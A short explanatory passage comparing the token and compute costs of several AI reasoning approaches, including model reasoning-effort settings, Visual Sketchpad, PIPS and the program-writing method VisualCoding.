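Even where a solver doesn't improve accuracy, it could save computation. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 6,616 reasoning tokens (roughly, pieces of words) per question at high effort, compared with 29 at low effort. Much of the benefit from the extra reasoning was on mathematical and algorithmic questions, where a short program could do some of this work with very little computation. The possible saving is smaller for GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 204 tokens at its highest setting, though companies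 count these tokens differently.

Structured input can also save tokens. Janjua and colleagues report that their method used far fewer than Visual Sketchpad, a system in which the model writes code and draws on images as it reasons. They also show a small VLM that used almost all of its 8,192-token limit trying to interpret the colours of a motion map, and then answered incorrectly. Stein and colleagues found PIPS cheaper to run than other methods that repeatedly revise their output.

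VisualCoding does most of its computation at the start. In the controlled tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro could propose up to 18 programs for jigsaws and 36 for each of the other families, and the method had to run each one on the training examples. After that, a program such as the jigsaw solver needs no VLM calls. Liu and colleagues give no prices or running times, so it isn't clear how many questions of one kind a user would have to ask before writing the program saved time or money.
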